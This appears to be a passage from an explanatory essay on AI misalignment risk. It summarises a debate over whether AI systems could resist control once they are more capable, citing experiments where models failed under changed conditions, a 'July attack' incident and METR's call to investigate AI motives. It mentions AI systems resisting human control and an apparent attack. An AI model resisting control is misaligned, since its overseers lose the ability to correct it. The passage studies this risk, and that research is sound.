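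Another reader replies that some risks may appear only at high levels of ability, just as people's desires stopped reliably leading to reproduction only after people had transformed their surroundings. Dubiński and colleagues' experiments make the general worry credible, since their models passed standard tests but failed when conditions changed. However, the experiments varied the wording of prompts and did not vary the models' ability.

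Barnett and colleagues expect a long intermediate period, rather than a leap from harmless systems to unstoppable ones. During that period, AI systems could resist control in some circumstances but not others, so developers could observe problems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a method which works while systems are too weak to resist must still work the first time a system could resist successfully. The July attack is the kind of intermediate case Barnett and colleagues have in mind, but correcting the behaviour would not by itself show what caused it. METR wants AI companies to investigate what motives lay behind the most serious incidents and how training and deployment produced those motives. Such investigations could test the third prediction more directly, especially if researchers first used the training records to predict what other systems would do.
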